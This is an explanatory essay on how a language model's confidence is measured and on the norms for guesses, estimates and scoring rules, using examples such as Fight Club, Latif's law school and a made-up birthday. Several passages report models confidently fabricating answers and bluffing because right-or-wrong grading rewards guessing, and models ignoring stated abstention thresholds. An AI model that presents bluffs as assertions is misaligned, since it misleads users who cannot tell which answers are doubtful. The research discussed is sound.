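# What a language model's stated confidence is, and which norms govern it

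## What counts as a language model's confidence?

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. People use these models to answer questions, and an answer is more useful with some sign of how far to trust it. Researchers call that sign the model's confidence and usually write it as a number from 0 to 1 or as a percentage. They have several ways of getting the number, which often give different results. Researchers also disagree about what the number is. "70%" could be a guess, an estimate, a prediction about text, or a claim that someone is responsible for, and each of these has its own standard of success.

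### One question, three numbers

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, sort the usual techniques for measuring a model's confidence into three groups. Their example is a model that is asked "Who directed *Fight Club*?" and correctly answers "David Fincher".

The simplest way to get a confidence level from a language model is to ask for one. If a user types "How confident are you that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" and the model writes "95%", that figure is its *stated confidence*. Stated confidence can also be a word such as "probably", but such words are imprecise. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people used and understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%.

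A second technique uses the *token probability*, which is the probability the network computed for the answer, rather than the text. Some researchers take the probability of the name "Fincher" itself. Others prompt the model with "Fincher directed *Fight Club*. True or False?" and take the probability of "True", a measure known as P(True).

The third is to ask the same question many times, in separate runs, and count how often the model answers "David Fincher". The share of runs that give this answer is the *sampling frequency*.

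Here is one invented set of results for a single model:

| Signal | How to get it | Value for "David Fincher" |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Ask for a percentage | 95% |
| Token probability | Read the network's output before the name appears | 62% (Quentin Tarantino 25%, Sofia Coppola 13%) |
| Sampling frequency | Run the question 100 times at a temperature of 0.5 | 83 of 100 |

All three can be accurate readings of the same network. To see how, one needs a little of the machinery.

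### Where the numbers come from

A model works on *tokens*, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. For every token in its vocabulary the network computes a score called a *logit*, which can be any real number. A function called *softmax* then turns the logits $u_1, u_2, \ldots$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, gives an example with a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". The logits 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". To produce text, the software usually picks a token at random according to the probabilities (*sampling*), adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text.

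*Temperature*, written $\tau$, is a setting that makes the lottery more or less lopsided. The software divides every logit by $\tau$ before applying softmax:

$$p_i(\tau) = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

A temperature of $\tau = 1$ leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the textbook example, $\tau = 0.5$ raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59 and $\tau = 0.1$ raises it to 0.95, while $\tau = 10$ makes the four words almost equally probable. Changing $\tau$ does not change the network or its logits.

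This explains two of the three *Fight Club* numbers. Dividing the logits by 0.5 has the same effect as squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1. If we treat each director's name as one token, squaring 0.62, 0.25 and 0.13 gives about 0.384, 0.063 and 0.017, and rescaling gives 0.83, 0.13 and 0.04. So a token probability of 62% and a sampling frequency of 83 in 100 can come from identical logits. Anyone who reports the 83 as the model's confidence is reporting a number that also depends on the temperature setting.

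Real answers run over several tokens, whose probabilities multiply. Keeling and Street note that a sequence of 50 words, each with probability 0.8, has an overall probability of about 0.000014. Length alone can therefore make an answer look doubtful, so some researchers use a length-normalized score instead. The same answer can also be given in different token sequences, such as "Fincher", "David Fincher" and "It was Fincher". *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that sampling methods therefore usually count answers by meaning rather than wording.

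Reasoning separates the signals further. Many current models write a chain of intermediate steps, a *trace*, before they answer. Write $q$ for the question, $c$ for a trace and $a$ for an answer. Then

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_c P(c \mid q)\, P(a \mid q, c)$$

The answer frequencies over repeated runs at a temperature of 1 approximate the left-hand side. A token probability taken at the end of one run is a single $P(a \mid q, c)$ from the right-hand side. Suppose that 70% of traces conclude Fincher and 30% Tarantino, and that each ends with a probability of 0.99 on its own conclusion. Any single run then shows near-certainty, even though only about 70% of runs answer Fincher. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) makes this difference explicit by defining a separate distribution over final answers for each point in the trace, from before the first step to after the last. The final jump in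 probability need not reflect any gain in knowledge. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text by having them reason and answer repeatedly with their earlier answers still in context. After one round, the probability of the answer was close to 1, but accuracy had not improved.

The stated "95%" is text, so the model samples it in the same way as every other word. "95" had its own token probability, and another run might have produced "90". Softmax does not make the stated percentage agree with the 0.62 that the network assigned to the name. Any agreement has to come from training, which Jurafsky and Martin divide into three stages. In *pretraining*, the network learns to predict the next token of an enormous body of text, with a penalty of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. *Instruction tuning* continues the training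 on examples of requests with good responses. *Preference alignment* then pushes the model towards the kind of response that people preferred when comparing two. A model could pick up the habit of writing "95%" at any of these stages, whether from people who wrote that way or from raters who liked it.

Whether the 95% carries information has to be tested. We can't conclude that it is empty just because the model learned by predicting tokens. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call the inference from that fact to "predicting tokens is all it does" the "redescription fallacy".

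### How far apart the signals are in practice

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared models' stated confidence with token probability on the same items. Stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher on average, and it was 60 to 78 points above the models' accuracy.

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models factual and mathematical questions. The stated confidence was 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 answers. It had almost no rank correlation (0.086, where 1 is a perfect match) with two other signals: agreement among repeated answers, and a classifier's output based on the network's internal activity. The researchers also offered the models a bet on the same questions, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and nothing for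 a pass. Answering scores better on average than passing when the chance of being right is above two thirds. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had stated a confidence of 90 or higher.

In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) found that stated confidence was the best of the signals they compared. They used 100 trivia questions and two model families, and measured how often a right answer would get a higher score than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Stated confidence scored 0.956 and 0.937. Agreement with three further runs scored 0.765 and 0.790, partly because the models repeated some mistakes in every run. This happened with four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight.

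*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini on 50 hard science questions and found all three signals weakly related to correctness, with too few questions to rank them. On a set of contest mathematics problems, the researchers could extract a stated confidence in only 3 of 50 cases. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons that contradict one another, and shows that the best signal can change with the method of measurement even when the answers are the same. So probably no signal is best in general. The three signals are different, and a result about one does not carry over to the others.

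Much of this evidence comes from small or older models, partly because of access. Measuring stated confidence takes one run and the text of the answer, sampling takes many runs, and token probabilities require access that companies often withhold. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", although GPT-5.1 still returned some. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out the temperature setting, and developers also cannot turn off these models' reasoning. An outsider can still count how often such a model repeats an answer, but cannot choose the sampling temperature.

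### Credence, calibration and the list of answers

Philosophers call confidence *credence*, a degree of belief in a proposition that runs from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone who would be as surprised by heads as by tails has a credence of 0.5 in each. Keeling and Street doubt that the techniques for obtaining the three signals would track a model's credences, even if models had them.

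*Calibration* is easier to check, because it compares numbers with results and takes no view on beliefs. A source is calibrated if, among the answers to which it attaches 70%, about 70% are right. In the notation of Ulmer and colleagues, with $\hat{y}$ for the answer, $y$ for the truth and $\hat{p}$ for the confidence:

$$P(y = \hat{y} \mid \hat{p}) = \hat{p}$$

Calibration is defined over a large group of answers, so a single reply about *Fight Club* is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated, whatever percentage comes with it. Each of the three signals can be calibrated or miscalibrated independently of the other two.

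Confidence in an answer also depends on what the alternatives are. Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, follow a standard approach in linguistics and treat a question as a *partition*, a list of answers of which exactly one is true. In their example, Latif has offers from four law schools, and the records of earlier applicants with the same choice suggest credences of 38% for Yale, 30% for Harvard, 20% for Stanford and 12% for NYU. Yale is the most probable of the four answers to "Where will Latif go?", but "yes" is less probable than "no", by 38% to 62%, when the question is "Will Latif go to Yale?" "Who directed *Fight Club*?" and "Fincher directed *Fight Club*. True or False?" differ in the same way, so the probability of the name and the probability of "True" are probabilities over different lists of answers.

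### One sentence, several acts

Besides the problem of which number to read, there is the problem of what act someone performs by giving an answer or a number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* entry uses the sentence "You'll be more punctual in the future", which can be a prediction, a command or a threat. The words and their content stay the same, but the act differs, and so does its *norm*, the standard by which an act of that kind is done well or badly. A prediction fails if the person keeps turning up late, while a command fails if the speaker had no authority to give it.

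Take the single word "Yale". A student meets Latif's case on a multiple-choice test, with the four schools as options and the past records in front of her, and ticks "Yale". She has done well, since no other box had a better chance, and it would be silly to demand how she knows. Now suppose Latif's parents ask an admissions officer where their son is going, and she says "Yale" on the strength of the same 38%. They can demand how she knows, and she has no good reply. Her answer was out of order even if Latif does turn up at Yale in September. She could have said "Probably Yale", but as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* entry observes, a speaker who moves from a flat statement to "probably" has swapped her claim for a weaker one. (At 38%, even "probably" is too strong.)

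A model's output allows at least four such readings:

- As a **guess**, it is an all-or-nothing answer chosen without certainty, and the question is whether it was the best pick.
- An **estimate** is a number offered as close to some unknown quantity, so one asks how close it came.
- Read as an **expectation**, the output is a set of probabilities for what comes next, and what matters is whether that distribution matches what does come next.
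- An **assertion** puts a statement forward as true, and the test is whether the speaker was entitled to say it.

These readings fit some signals better than others. "95%" looks like an estimate, though it is less clear whether it estimates the share of such answers that are right or the network's own 62%. It could also be an assertion about the model's state. The token probability is a natural candidate for an expectation but a poor one for an assertion, since the network computes it whether or not anyone sees it. The 83 in 100 is an experimenter's count across runs, not something the model stated, though the answer in each run might be a guess or an assertion.

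The name "David Fincher" can be a guess or an assertion, and the difference matters even when the answer is true. If 62% is a fair measure of the model's grounds, Fincher was the best pick of the three directors, so the guess was a good one. But a speaker with a 38% chance of being wrong should not have asserted it without qualification.

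## Is a model's answer a guess?

Calling "David Fincher" a good guess presupposes a standard for guesses, and that standard can't just be that a guess should be as likely as possible to be true. Dorst and Mandelkern show why with the example of Latif's choice of law school, where the chances are 38% for Yale, 30% for Harvard, 20% for Stanford and 12% for NYU. They wrote about people, but their theory needs only a list of answers with a probability for each. For a language model, the probabilities can come from token probabilities or sampling frequencies, whether or not the model has credences.

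### Good guesses and odd ones

Suppose a friend with these credences has to guess where Latif will go. "Yale" and "Yale or Harvard" would both be sensible replies. "Not Yale" would be odd, although at 62% it is more likely to be true than "Yale". "Yale, Stanford or NYU" would also be odd because it leaves out Harvard, even though it is more probable than "Yale or Harvard" (70% against 68%).

Simple rules can't account for this pattern. "Only guess what is more likely than not" forbids "Yale". "Guess the single most probable school" forbids "Yale or Harvard". A rule that allows any guess with at least a certain probability needs a threshold of 38% or lower to allow "Yale", but then it also allows "Harvard or Stanford", which has a probability of 50%.

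Dorst and Mandelkern, who build on work by the philosopher Ben Holguín, propose these constraints instead:

- **Filtering:** a guess that includes one answer must include every answer that is more probable. "Not Yale" amounts to "Harvard, Stanford or NYU", which leaves out the favourite.
- **Fit:** a guess must consist of whole answers from the list. "Yale, and it's cold in London today" fails because it adds something the question did not ask about.
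- **Optionality:** a guess may name any number of answers, from one to the whole list.

Unless two schools are tied, this leaves exactly one good guess of each size. Which guesses are good also depends on the question. If the question is whether Latif will go to Yale, "no" is a better guess than "yes".

### What a guess is worth

Dorst and Mandelkern attribute the constraints to a trade-off. A guesser wants to be both right and informative, but the more a guess rules out, the less likely it is to be true.

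To put numbers on this, let $P(p)$ be the probability of a guess $p$, and let $Q_p$ be the share of the listed answers that it rules out. "Yale" rules out three schools of four, so its share is 3/4. A false guess is worth 0, however specific it was: if Latif goes to Stanford, "Yale" and "Yale or Harvard" were both simply wrong. A true guess that rules out nothing is worth 1. The value of a true guess then rises with the share it rules out, towards a maximum of $J$, a number that measures how much the guesser cares about being informative. The expression $J^{Q_p}$ behaves in this way, because $J^0 = 1$ and $J^1 = J$. The expected value of a guess is therefore

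$$E(p) = P(p)\cdot J^{Q_p} + (1-P(p))\cdot 0 = P(p)\cdot J^{Q_p}$$

Here are the results for Latif with two values of $J$:

| Guess | Probability | Share ruled out | Value at J = 5 | Value at J = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 0.38 | 3/4 | 1.27 | **2.45** |
| Yale or Harvard | 0.68 | 1/2 | **1.52** | 2.36 |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 0.88 | 1/4 | 1.32 | 1.64 |
| One of the four | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
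| Not Yale | 0.62 | 1/4 | 0.93 | 1.15 |

The best guess is "Yale or Harvard" at $J = 5$ and "Yale" at $J = 12$. The two guesses score equally when $0.38\,J^{3/4} = 0.68\,J^{1/2}$, which gives $J = (0.68/0.38)^4 \approx 10.25$. The best guess names three schools when $J$ is between 1.67 and 2.80, and all four when $J$ is below 1.67.

"Not Yale" is never the best guess, whatever $J$ is, because it rules out one school, just as "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" does, but is less probable. Adding the remark about London to "Yale" also makes a worse guess, because the answer becomes less likely to be true without ruling out another school.

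Dorst and Mandelkern treat $J$ as part of the guesser's state of mind and let it vary from question to question. People often signal it, for instance by saying "Yale, surely" or "I'd guess Yale, but it's hard to say". They also distinguish having a best guess from voicing one. If someone threatens to punch you unless you name the exact number of jellybeans in a jar, you should say "457" or some other number. You'd be responding to the threat, so your reply would show little about how much you value being informative. A language model's answer raises the same problem, because training may have pressured the model to answer.

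### Other accounts of guessing

Skipper's *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs* keeps the trade-off but rejects the formula. His main example is a golf tournament in which Tiger Woods has a 98% chance of winning, Phil Mickelson 1%, and everyone else 1% between them. At $J = 5$, "Woods" is a better guess than "Woods or Mickelson" if the other players are listed as a single entry. If they are listed separately, "Woods or Mickelson" becomes the better guess once the list reaches 159 names, although neither man's chances have changed. On a list that long, adding a second name to the guess hardly reduces the share of the list it rules out.

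Skipper therefore measures how specific a guess is by $\log(n/c)$, where $n$ is the number of answers on the list and $c$ is the number the guess leaves open. The expected value becomes

$$E(p) = P(p)\cdot J^{\log(n/c)} = P(p)\cdot\left(\frac{n}{c}\right)^{\log J}$$

Now $n$ multiplies the value of every guess by the same factor, so the length of the list no longer affects which guess is better. In Latif's case, the best guess still narrows from four schools to one as $J$ rises, and it is "Yale" when $J$ is above about 2.32.

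Skipper's account gives up Optionality. In a three-horse race with chances of 50%, 26% and 24%, no value of $J$ makes the first two horses the best guess. Skipper accepts this, since it is odd to name the second horse and leave out a third that is almost as likely to win. Dorst and Mandelkern notice the same oddness but attribute it to a tendency to avoid splitting near-ties, so on their view the guess is still permissible.

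Horowitz (2026), in *Guesswork*, starts from a different problem, which is how a credence of 0.75 can be accurate when it is neither true nor false. She answers that credences are accurate insofar as they license true guesses. She defines a guess as a forced choice between two propositions by someone whose only aim is to choose a true one. Your credences license choosing an option if you think it at least as likely as the other. Both options may be absurd. If they are that the moon is made of green cheese and that the next seven cars to pass will all be green Toyotas, you should pick the Toyotas. A guess counts for or against your accuracy only when exactly one option is true.

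To apply this to the *Fight Club* example, we treat the token probabilities (62% for Fincher, 25% for Tarantino and 13% for Coppola) as credences. They license guessing "Fincher" over "Tarantino", which counts in the model's favour because "Fincher" is true. They also license "Tarantino" over "Coppola", but that guess does not count because both answers are false. A model with 95% on Fincher would make the same choices, so we need other pairings to distinguish the two models. One is "Fincher directed it" against "this die will land below six" (83% probable). The 95% model should pick Fincher and the 62% model should pick the die, so if the die shows a six, only the 95% model has guessed correctly.

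Horowitz deliberately sets aside the cases that interest Dorst and Mandelkern. She considers guesses between two options, where being informative doesn't matter, so the guesser doesn't have to trade accuracy against informativeness. Her account therefore explains which of two answers a set of credences supports, but leaves open whether anyone should answer.

Quillien, Bramley and Lucas (2025), in *Lossy encoding of distributions in judgment under uncertainty*, think of a guess as a compressed summary of everything the speaker considers possible. A listener who hears "red or green" infers that red and green are each more likely than the colours left out, say $\gamma$ times as likely, and has no reason to favour one of the two. The best guess is the one that brings the listener's resulting distribution $Q_g$ closest to the speaker's distribution $P$. Their measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler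 divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q_g) = \sum_i P(i)\,\log\frac{P(i)}{Q_g(i)}$$

An urn holds 5 red balls, 3 green, 3 yellow and 1 blue. With $\gamma = 4$, the divergence is 0.10 for "red", 0.11 for "red or green" and 0.03 for "red, green or yellow". The two-colour guess is the worst because it wrongly suggests that green is more common than yellow. Quillien and colleagues prove that Dorst and Mandelkern's formula cannot produce this pattern, because under it anyone who prefers one colour to two must also prefer two to three.

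Their first pair of experiments, with 38 and 39 participants, tested the accounts on urns like this one. People rated guesses of one, two, three and four colours on a scale from 1 to 9. The average ratings mostly followed the probability that the guess was true, and the best-fitting value of $J$ for the group was 1, which means no weight on being informative. Among the exceptions was an urn with nine balls of one colour and one each of three others, where people preferred the one-colour guess (75% likely) to the three-colour guess (92%).

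Participants also differed in ways the averages did not show. About half rated by probability alone, and the compression model was the best fit for about two thirds of the rest. Quillien and colleagues conclude that people use different strategies. This is a problem for Dorst and Mandelkern's theory as a description of what people do, but less of one as an account of which guesses are rational. It also means that any one theory may fail to predict how a model's user reads a bare answer.

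### A made-up birthday

The accounts differ on a typical model error. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to reply with a day and month only if it knew. In three attempts it answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", but the correct date is in autumn.

Suppose the model has no evidence about the date, so all 365 dates are equally likely. On Dorst and Mandelkern's formula, one date is a better guess than two only if $J$ exceeds $2^{365}$, a number with 110 digits. Even at $J = 55$, the best guess covers about 91 dates, roughly a season. On Skipper's formula, a single date is the best guess whenever $J$ exceeds $e$, or about 2.72. Horowitz would allow either date in a forced choice between two. For Quillien and colleagues, a bare date is a bad guess because it suggests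 that one day is more likely than the others, when "it could be any day" would describe the distribution exactly.

So a made-up date can count as a good guess if the guesser cares enough about being specific or has to give an answer. It isn't clear that either condition held here, since the prompt didn't force the model to choose a date and requested one only if the model knew it.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

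Kalai and colleagues offer a two-step explanation of why a model would give a date anyway, starting with pretraining. If a birthday appears only once in the training data, a network can't work it out from the rest of the text, so even error-free data leads to errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, we should expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

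The second step explains why later training doesn't replace these errors with "I don't know". Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention. If the model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns none, so answering is the better choice however small $p$ is. A model that bluffs whenever it is unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, might give partial credit for "I don't know".

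Developers choose data and methods partly by these scores, so the incentive can shape the models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a simple remedy, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. On 4,326 factual questions, this lowered Grok 4's accuracy from 49% to 36%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With one point deducted for each error, however, it raised the average score from 0.02 to 0.21. The experiment shows that scoring by accuracy alone favours guessing, but it does not measure how much of today's guessing such scoring caused.

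### When answering pays

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalize errors and to state the penalty in the question. They choose a threshold $t$ between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. For a model whose answer has probability $p$, answering beats abstaining when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$. Expanding both sides and cancelling $-pt$ leaves $p > t$, so answering is worthwhile only when credence exceeds the threshold.

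A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 means 3 points and 0.9 means 9. A model with a credence of 0.62 in Fincher that answers would score 0.24 points on average at the first threshold, −0.52 at the second and −2.80 at the third. Fincher is the most probable name at all three, but naming him gains points on average only at the first. The bet that Ghosh, Kumar and Garg offered to small models followed this rule, with a threshold of two thirds.

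The 2026 paper uses an equivalent version that is easier to explain and to relate to Dorst and Mandelkern's theory: 1 point for a right answer, $t$ for abstaining and 0 for an error. Suppose Latif's friend may either name one school or decline to narrow the list. On Dorst and Mandelkern's formula, naming Yale is better when $0.38 \cdot J^{3/4} > 1$, that is, when 0.38 exceeds $J^{-3/4}$. So $J^{-3/4}$ is the threshold, corresponding to $t$, and someone who states a threshold is in effect telling the guesser how much a specific answer is worth. A threshold of 0.75 corresponds to a $J$ of about 1.47, while right-or-wrong grading, with its threshold of 0, corresponds to an infinite $J$.

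Stating the rule does not guarantee that a model will follow it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a rescaled version of the rule supplies an incentive but cannot ensure that the model knows its own chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues tested the rule on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points, each would have scored higher by never answering. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also found that models kept answering on two hard sets of questions when the penalty far outweighed the possible gain.

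Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the effect of the threshold from that of the wording in tests of 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters). At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, some models answered questions at a high threshold that they had declined at a lower one, which is inconsistent if their credences stayed the same.

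These models may not have known their chances of being right, but that cannot be the whole explanation, at least in small models. Moon told them the probability that a candidate answer was correct and asked whether to give it. They scored 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. Models also sometimes abstain too often. Moon cites earlier work in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions although the stated threshold was only 10%.

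This makes it hard to interpret a model's answering or abstaining as a decision about whether a guess is worth making. Researchers can still measure how readily it answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) let models abstain freely on 1,000 questions and estimated the confidence at which each model was equally likely to answer or abstain. This implicit threshold describes the model's behavior, and users normally don't know its value.

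### Are false answers "shameless guesses"?

In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (2026), Scott Alexander says he thinks these errors should be called guesses rather than hallucinations. He filled in bubble C on multiple-choice tests when he didn't know the answer. But he never wrote "Thomas Edison" for every question about an inventor, although he estimates it would have been right one time in ten. He would have been even less willing to make up an essay on the cotton gin with an invented historian, because the tiny chance of a better grade wasn't worth the embarrassment. Alexander argues that models do make up such answers because they have no shame and their training rewards lucky guesses without punishing wrong ones.

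This is partly right as an account of where the errors come from. It fits the right-or-wrong grading that Kalai and colleagues describe, but it fits pretraining less well, because the network does not score points there for a lucky pick. The $-\log p$ penalty is about ten times as large when the network assigns a probability of 0.001 to the token that came next as when it assigns 0.5. Pretraining therefore penalizes misplaced confidence, but the penalty is for a badly spread distribution, not a false sentence.

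Alexander also says that the model gives its "real best guess" while knowing that the guess is probably wrong. He cites findings that features related to deception are active inside models when they make things up, but he names no study. Even if the findings hold, this activity might indicate fiction or uncertainty as easily as knowledge that the answer is unlikely. He first wanted to call the errors lies, but friends talked him out of it by arguing that the model has no better answer to hide.

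Many of these answers would be poor even as guesses. Software that samples its answers will sometimes produce "Sofia Coppola", which has a probability of only 13%, and this breaks Filtering. An invented source or a needless detail makes the whole reply less likely to be true, and it also breaks Fit if the question didn't ask for it.

The larger difficulty is with "shameless", if it means that there is nothing to be ashamed of. A guess is excusable when the other person knows it is one. Horowitz cites the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who argued that people can say they are guessing to signal that they don't stand behind a claim. A student who ticks bubble C doesn't need to say this, because examiners know that students guess. The essay on the cotton gin is different because it cites a historian, which makes it look like the result of research. A teacher who believed it would have a fair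 complaint. Alexander seems to draw the line in roughly the same place, since he found it easy to tick a box and impossible to invent a source.

A chat with a language model is usually closer to the essay than to the bubble. The user asks a question without setting a threshold and gets a fluent answer that looks the same whether the model's grounds are strong or weak. Knowing that models make mistakes doesn't help the user identify the doubtful answers. A user who treated every answer as a guess for that reason would have to distrust the model on the capital of France as much as on an obscure birthday.

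A model can mark individual answers as doubtful. *I-CALM* (2026) uses a prompt that offers 1 point for a right answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for an error, so answering has the higher expected score only when the model's credence is above 0.7. A model that says "I don't know" must also give its best guess and its confidence in that guess, each under its own label. With a credence of 0.62, the model should answer the *Fight Club* question with "I don't know" and then give "David Fincher" as its best guess at 0.62, so that the user gets the same name as before but is told it is a guess.

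## Is a stated percentage an estimate?

If a model is asked who directed *Fight Club* and replies "David Fincher, 0.62", the name is a guess and the number looks more like an estimate. The guess is either right or wrong, but 0.62 wouldn't be exactly right in either case. Whether it is a good estimate depends on what it estimates and how we measure its closeness to that quantity.

### Zero, one or 3.3 bugs

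Suppose a program has no bugs with probability 0.4, one bug with probability 0.3 and ten bugs with probability 0.3. If someone asks how many bugs it has, there are at least three reasonable answers. The most probable number is 0. The median, which splits the probability as evenly as possible into lower and higher values, is 1. The expectation is the average weighted by probability:

$$0.4 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 10 = 3.3$$

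| Answer | Chance of being exactly right | Average error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (most probable) | **40%** | 3.3 | 30.3 |
| 1 (median) | 30% | **3.1** | 24.7 |
| 3.3 (expectation) | 0% | 4.0 | **19.4** |

The best answer is 0 if only the exact number wins a prize, and 1 if each bug by which the answer is off costs a dollar. If large errors are much worse than small ones, the best answer is 3.3, even though it is certain to be wrong. 3.3 is also the right number for planning, because a manager with 100 such programs should expect about 330 bugs in total. Adding up the most likely number for each program would give her 0.

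Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, takes the distinction between guesses and estimates from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. If you guess that a baseball player will get two hits in his next ten attempts, you are just as wrong if he gets three as if he gets ten. If two is your estimate, you do much better if he gets three. You might also use his batting average to estimate 3.27 hits, though that would be a silly guess because nobody can get a fraction of a hit.

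Someone can make an estimate without calculating an expectation from probabilities. Pruss (2021), in *Best estimates and credences*, imagines watching people play a slot machine and recording only the number of games and the total won. The average might be $0.94 a game, although the machine pays out only whole dollars. That average is his best estimate of a payout, even though he has no probabilities for the particular payouts. Likewise, a language model could state a good estimate even if nothing in the network corresponded to a full distribution over the possible values.

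### A number between false and true

A percentage attached to a statement can be an estimate of the statement's *truth-value*, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. If the credence that Fincher directed *Fight Club* is 0.62, the expected truth-value is $0.62 \times 1 + 0.38 \times 0 = 0.62$. The actual truth-value can't be 0.62, just as the program can't have 3.3 bugs, but Fincher did direct the film, so 0.62 is closer to the actual value of 1 than 0.3 is.

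Joyce treats credences in general as estimates of truth-value. In *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009), he gives the example of the statement that the top card of a well-shuffled deck is a spade. A quarter is a fine estimate of the statement's truth-value, but the only sensible guesses are 0 and 1. Joyce therefore proposes to judge full beliefs as guesses and credences as estimates.

The idea has roots in the work of the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. As Berkovitz explains in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, de Finetti took expectation as basic and treated a person's probability for an event as her expectation of a quantity that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Most theorists instead define expectations in terms of probabilities. De Finetti also denied that objective probabilities exist, so on his view "70%" could not be a guess at an event's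 real chance.

One can accept Joyce's account without going that far. Even if there are objective chances, a credence is not always an estimate of one. Someone who has glimpsed a fair coin after it landed can be 95% sure of heads while knowing that the chance of heads was 50%. The same goes for most questions people ask language models, such as who directed a film, because the answers are not a matter of chance.

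Estimates of truth-values also provide estimates of frequencies, because expectations add. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in each of 100 answers should expect 70 of them to be right. So a stated "70%" can estimate both whether this answer is true and what share of similar answers are true. The probability the network assigns to the answer's tokens is a different quantity. If answers with a token probability of 62% are right 80% of the time, "80%" is the better estimate of the truth-value, although it would be wrong as a report of the token probability.

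### Why squared error rewards honesty

Closeness to the truth-value can be measured in several ways, and some of them reward people for misreporting their credences. Let $p$ be a person's credence in a statement and $q$ the number she reports. The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the squared distance between the report and the truth-value. The penalty is $(1-q)^2$ if the statement is true and $q^2$ if it is false, so she should expect a penalty of

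$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p - 2pq + q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Her report $q$ affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise, so the honest report is the best one. The second term is the penalty that remains because she is uncertain.

If the penalty is the plain distance instead of its square, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q) + (1-p)q = p + (1-2p)q$$

When $p$ is above one half, $1-2p$ is negative, so the penalty keeps falling as $q$ rises and is lowest at $q = 1$. Here are the expected penalties for someone with a credence of 0.62:

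| Report | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 62% | **0.236** | 0.471 |
| 95% | 0.345 | 0.392 |
| 100% | 0.380 | **0.380** |

When reports are scored by absolute error, the best report for any credence above one half is "true", so the report becomes a guess instead of an estimate. As in the bugs example, the expectation does best on squared error and the median does best on absolute error. If a quantity is 1 with probability 0.62 and otherwise 0, its median is 1.

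Joyce uses a fair die to illustrate a problem with measuring inaccuracy by absolute error. A sensible person has a credence of 5/6 that any given face won't come up. But under this measure, she would expect to do better by being certain, for every face, that it won't come up, even though one of them must.

Other powers of the error also distort the report. Joyce's general formula gives a best report of about 0.73 for a credence of 0.62 if the penalty is the error to the power 1.5, and about 0.56 if it is the error cubed. Among these powers, only the square makes the best report equal to the credence for every credence.

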